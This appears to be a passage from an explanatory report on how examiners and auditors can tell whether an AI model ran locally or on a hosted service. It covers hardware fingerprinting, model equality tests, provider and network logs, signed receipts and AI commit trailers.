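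Anthropic and OpenAI have followed. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December that Claude can run inside customers' own data centres for the first time, on installations called AWS AI Factories. Customers provide the space and power, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs and runs the machines. Prompts and answers stay within the customer's security perimeter, and Anthropic cannot access them. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among the organisations interested. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) report that OpenAI's models are available on the same terms.

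Whether this counts as local use depends on why someone is asking. If local use means running a model on hardware that the user controls, Claude in an AI Factory is still hosted. AWS operates the machines, and Business Quarter notes that customers manage the installation through an AWS region, one of the company's ordinary groups of data centres. Customers never receive a copy of the weights that they could run as they like. Under that definition, hosted use can therefore still be inferred from closed weights. The inference also holds for most of Google's arrangements, though a disconnected Gemini system comes close to local use.

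A hospital or bank that worries about confidential data wants to know whether its prompts left the building. An AI Factory keeps them inside as well as the customer's own server would, so a text by Claude no longer proves that anything went outside. The customer reaches Claude through the same Bedrock interface as in the public cloud, so the wording would not show whether the text came from the AI Factory or the public cloud. If the watermark applies in an AI Factory as it does elsewhere on Amazon's cloud, detecting it would not show whether the prompts left the building either.

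Few texts have come from such systems so far. Business Quarter reports that an AI Factory normally takes three to six months to install once the customer's data centre is ready, although organisations that already have one might get Claude sooner. If an examiner is sure that Claude wrote a student's essay or a story sent to a magazine, they can safely assume that it came from an outside service. For a bank memo, the examiner would first have to find out whether the bank has an AI Factory and, if so, which of its two connections to Claude the employee used.

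## Evidence that can show where a model ran

A hospital gives its staff an AI assistant on an internal web page and tells them that the model runs on the hospital's own server. To check this, an auditor can send the page questions of their own choosing, hundreds of times if necessary, and compare the answers with those from systems they already know. A finished discharge summary cannot show whether the claim is true. The auditor can also look for records such as logs.

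### Rounding differences between systems

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a computer rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. But adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 to that gives 101. Real chips round much more finely, but a language model does billions of additions for each token, and different chips and programs do them in different orders.

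These tiny differences can occasionally change an answer. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B whether England had lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. They ran it on three inference systems, each with a GPU, software for the attention calculation (which relates each token to the earlier ones) and an engine that schedules requests. The temperature was zero, so the software always chose the more likely answer.

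| Engine | Attention software | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.562 | 0.438 |

The first system would answer "No" and the third "Yes", although the weights and the question are the same. One such answer is weak evidence, so Wimbauer and colleagues used 5,000 yes-or-no questions and 1,700 requests to repeat an odd string of characters hidden in a text. They also used 150 prompts with a number hidden in a very long passage and 100 requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. They sent all of these to 30 systems, built from four engines, six kinds of attention software and three GPUs, and trained a separate classifier to identify each component. They did this for three open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

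At temperature zero, the classifiers identified every component correctly with as few as 113 prompts. The answers have no randomness, so the classifier only has to match them to answers it has already seen. At higher temperatures, the researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt, and the classifier took a majority vote. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
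|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

Fifty answers to each of 113 prompts means 5,650 requests, which a service could easily block by limiting how many each customer may send.

### From the chip to the owner

This method only works if the auditor knows the model and its system prompt and has a reference copy of every candidate system. The copies must also run at the same temperature as the system being audited. When Wimbauer and colleagues trained at one temperature above zero and tested at another, accuracy in identifying the engine fell to between 38% and 49%. They consider the method infeasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders cannot build copies of them.

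Zhang and colleagues identified GPUs with 84–100% accuracy when they knew the model and could see its output scores. When they did not know the model, they were at best three times as accurate as guessing. In tests on image-recognition models, they could not distinguish two Nvidia cards, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because both do the calculations in the same way and so leave identical traces.

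Even a perfect fingerprint can identify only the software and the chip, and anyone can buy or rent the same ones. Fingerprinting is therefore better at ruling a machine out than at confirming it. Suppose the hospital's server has an L4 chip. If the fingerprint shows an H100, the page must be passing its requests to another machine. If it shows an L4, and one in five outside hosts uses the same chip and software, the match is only five times as likely if the model ran on the hospital's server as it is if the model ran on an outside host.

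Both conclusions are weaker if the classifier makes mistakes. At a temperature of 0.6, it identified the GPU correctly 59% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other two chips, it is about three times as likely to answer "H100" when the model ran on an H100 as when it ran on an L4.

Wimbauer and colleagues tested only data-centre GPUs, so their results do not show how well the method would recognise a laptop or gaming PC. Recognising one of these would be a more direct sign of local use, but an auditor who can send prompts to a model on someone's laptop will usually have the laptop already.

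### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor who cares less about the chip than about whether two systems behave alike can compare their answers directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a commercial endpoint and to a trusted reference copy, then compute a score:

difference = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

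Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference copy answers "cold and grey" and "cold and wet", and the endpoint answers "warm and dry" and "warm and grey". If each word is one token, the two answers within each set match at two positions, while answers from different sets match at 1.25 positions on average. The score is the sum of the two within-set similarities minus twice the average similarity between sets, or 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.25) = 1.5.

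To judge whether a score of 1.5 is large, the software reshuffles the four answers into new pairs and scores those. The other two pairings score 0 and −1.5. The real pairing scores highest, but that would happen a third of the time by chance, so a useful test needs many more answers.

Gao and colleagues altered models with watermarking and several levels of quantisation. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the altered models at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting models that stored their parameters in 16 bits instead of 32. Cai and colleagues, whose classifiers could not recognise individual answers from quantised models, also found that tests of this kind catch some substitutions and miss others.

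In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven, including all four of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that the company learned of the research only when it was released.

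*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* introduces a newer test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 answers on a local copy and scores every answer, including the endpoint's, by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the two systems match, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. The prompts look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

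A test can show that two systems differ without showing why, and the cause may be trivial. Many providers add system prompts to unaltered models. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so in *AgentProv*, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and the rank-based test did so 53% of the time. If the hospital's page adds its own instructions to each request, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the hospital's server isn't answering.

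Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by offering a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and counting how often it picks each one. System prompts rarely change that choice, and their test wrongly rejected only 7% of the honest models. But the provider's prompt is one of the few things that might distinguish a hosted service from a bare copy of the same model, and their test doesn't use it.

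### One-word answers on different hosts

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured how much the pattern of a model's one-word answers changes when another company runs it. The study gave 165 models ten one-word tasks, such as naming a random number or flipping a coin, in four languages. Asked 30 times in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner scored the difference between two sets of answers from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common).

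| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model on two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

Changing the host changes the answers, but usually much less than changing the model does. For 10 of 34 pairs of hosts, the same model's answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is 0.463 apart, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. One pair did differ by much more than that, with Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare 0.716 from the same model on Parasail.

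In *Forty Questions*, the study of one-word answers described earlier, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using 40 answers. The researcher then tested it on ten of the models, which answered under code names through a second host, DeepInfra. The method identified all ten using nearly all the questions, and eight using the best twenty. This test was a little easier than it looks, because some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra too.

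In the larger check of 96 endpoints, 22 gave answers measurably different from those of other hosts running the same model, but 18 of the 22 still matched the right model. Some of the differences came from settings. For example, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the model reason before answering, but three never did. Anyone running the model at home could choose either setting.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found larger differences by asking for random numbers and strings. They could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, and attributed the differences to quantisation and low-level GPU routines. But according to *Forty Questions*, a general text classifier could not distinguish the providers by their ordinary prose, which is all an examiner with a finished text has.

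A signature this stable across hosts is weak evidence of where the model ran. The small differences that remain could still help an auditor who collects new answers from the hospital's server and every likely outside host, using the same prompts and settings for each.

All these tests examine the system that answers on the day of the test. If a nurse drafted the discharge summary in March and the hospital changed suppliers in June, an audit in December would examine the wrong system. For a text that already exists, records from when it was written are usually better evidence.

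### Provider logs

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can record the account, the time, the model, the prompt and the answer. If the disputed passage appears as an answer in such a log, the examiner has very strong evidence, much stronger than any stylistic method can provide, that the provider's system produced it and that the user's prompt went to the provider's servers.

The provider can search its logs, and the administrator of a company account can often see some of them. Individuals can usually look through their chat history. A teacher or an editor normally has no access, though a court may be able to order a search. An outsider also needs to know which company to ask, and a watermark can help identify it.

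A request may pass through several companies, which may keep different records. In the audit of 96 endpoints, one host advertised Llama 4 Maverick but seemed to be running Google's Gemma 4. OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Those counts match Gemma's exactly, whereas Llama would have used 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the numbers, and within a week the endpoint was no longer listed. The host's own log might have named the wrong model, but OpenRouter's billing records showed the mismatch.

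Bills can also show that a provider has added hidden instructions. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Such a surplus is a sign of a hosted service, but the bill doesn't show what the extra text contains or whether OpenRouter or the model's developer added it.

A missing provider log is weak evidence that the model ran locally. Providers may delete logs after a set period, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none. The writer may have used a personal account or edited the answer too heavily for a search to find it. Logs also create privacy risks. In the hospital's case, a provider's log containing the patient's details would prove the breach but also make it worse by storing those details. Searching everyone's conversations for one passage would expose people who have nothing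 to do with the dispute.

### Network and device logs

A hospital or company can often see which outside services its computers contact. A firewall log might show that a nurse's computer connected to an AI provider two minutes before the summary appeared in the patient's file. The log normally wouldn't show what the computer sent, because the traffic is encrypted. The pattern of traffic can still reveal more than the address. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) cites research that identified AI coding tools from encrypted network traffic alone.

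Network logs are most useful for ruling out a hosted model. If the server had no outside connection while it was producing the text, no outside provider could have produced it there. The hospital's technicians can also cut the server's internet connection and see whether the assistant on the web page still answers. This test works only if every route out of the building is closed, and it shows how the page works now, not how it worked in March. It also can't rule out that a nurse used an assistant on a phone and pasted in the result.

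A local model leaves traces on the computer that ran it, such as model files of several gigabytes, saved chats and the engine's own logs. These are the most direct evidence of local use, especially if a saved chat contains the disputed passage. Without such a chat, the files show only that the person could have run the model. The owner can delete or alter the traces, and may have a reason to, so an investigator should copy the disk before that can happen. Employers can usually examine work computers, but examining a personal laptop normally requires its owner's consent or a legal order.

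If the prompt, settings and random seed (the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws) survive, the examiner can also try to reproduce the text. With the same seed and calculations, the model should write the same text, but a different system may pick a different word at the first close choice. An exact match on the laptop would therefore be good evidence that the model ran there, particularly if the supposed host produced different text. Wimbauer and colleagues did not test this use of rounding differences.

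A failed match would be weaker evidence than a successful one. *Forty Questions* cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, because the number of requests a server processes together can change the rounding in its calculations. This problem may not occur on a single-user laptop, but it is probably unavoidable on a busy host.

Collecting network and device logs intrudes on people's privacy more than running a text through a detector does. A complete firewall log also records visits to the websites of banks, doctors and trade unions. Some employers decrypt their staff's traffic, which would let them read the prompts but would also expose passwords and private messages.

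### Signed records

A digital signature proves that a record came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Plain text can't carry signed metadata, but a provider could issue a separate signed receipt containing the time, the model's name and a digital fingerprint of the answer. Anyone with the text and the receipt could check that they matched, without access to the provider's logs.

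The receipt would prove that the provider had vouched for those details. It would show where the model ran only if the provider included the location and the examiner believed the provider. A user who wanted to conceal hosted use could throw the receipt away, and changing a single character of the text would mean it no longer matched the receipt. Receipts that named the account would also link people's writing to their identity.

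Signatures are also weak evidence of local use, because the person who controls the computer can usually sign whatever they like. A signature from the chip itself would be more trustworthy. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the software it is running. Cai and colleagues propose using this where tests of a model's output are unreliable, but it works only if the provider adopts it. The signed statement describes the chip and its software, so the examiner would still need to know where the chip was.

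Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, at least for checking which model ran, but they were far too slow when Gao and colleagues reviewed them. One system from 2022 took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a network with 68 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter language model is about a thousand times larger and makes a new prediction for every token.

### Commit trailers and other marks in code

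Programmers record changes to a project as commits, each with a short message. Some AI coding tools end this message with a line called a trailer, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Anyone who can see the project can read the trailer, so this evidence takes almost no effort to collect.

Ghaleb looked for such marks in pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. A widely used dataset labelled 6,618 pull requests as human because they came from people's own accounts. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit signs of AI help, such as a trailer added by an AI tool or a link to an AI session. Ghaleb did not count ordinary co-author lines, which people also use to credit colleagues.

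The real share is probably higher. Ghaleb trained a classifier to recognise AI tools' pull requests after removing the explicit marks, then ran it on the human-labelled ones. It gave 87 of them a probability above 0.9 of coming from an AI tool. The original text of 39% of those 87 contained an explicit mark, compared with 5% of all the human-labelled ones. The classifier therefore found real AI use from style alone, and some of the other 61% are probably AI-assisted too.

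The remaining clues come mostly from how the tools describe their changes. Ghaleb tested five tools and could identify the tool with an F1 of 0.89 from its descriptions and commit messages, compared with 0.59 from its code. GitHub Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", while OpenAI's Codex wrote very short messages.

Removing all the explicit marks lowered the F1 across the five tools only from 0.97 to 0.95, but for Claude Code it fell from 0.72 to 0.45. This makes Claude Code the easiest of the five to hide, since a user can switch off its trailer with one line of configuration. A trailer can also appear when the tool wasn't used, because anyone can type or copy one. Some pull requests contain marks from two tools. Eleven from Cursor also carried Claude Code's trailer, which suggests that their authors had used both.

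A trailer names the tool, which may run on a different computer from the model. When Ghaleb describes developers running coding agents "locally", he means that the program editing the files is on their own machine. Claude Code on a laptop normally sends its requests, including parts of the project's code, to a hosted Claude model, so its trailer is evidence of hosted use. A Cursor trailer is less informative about the model, because Cursor lets developers choose among models from several companies.
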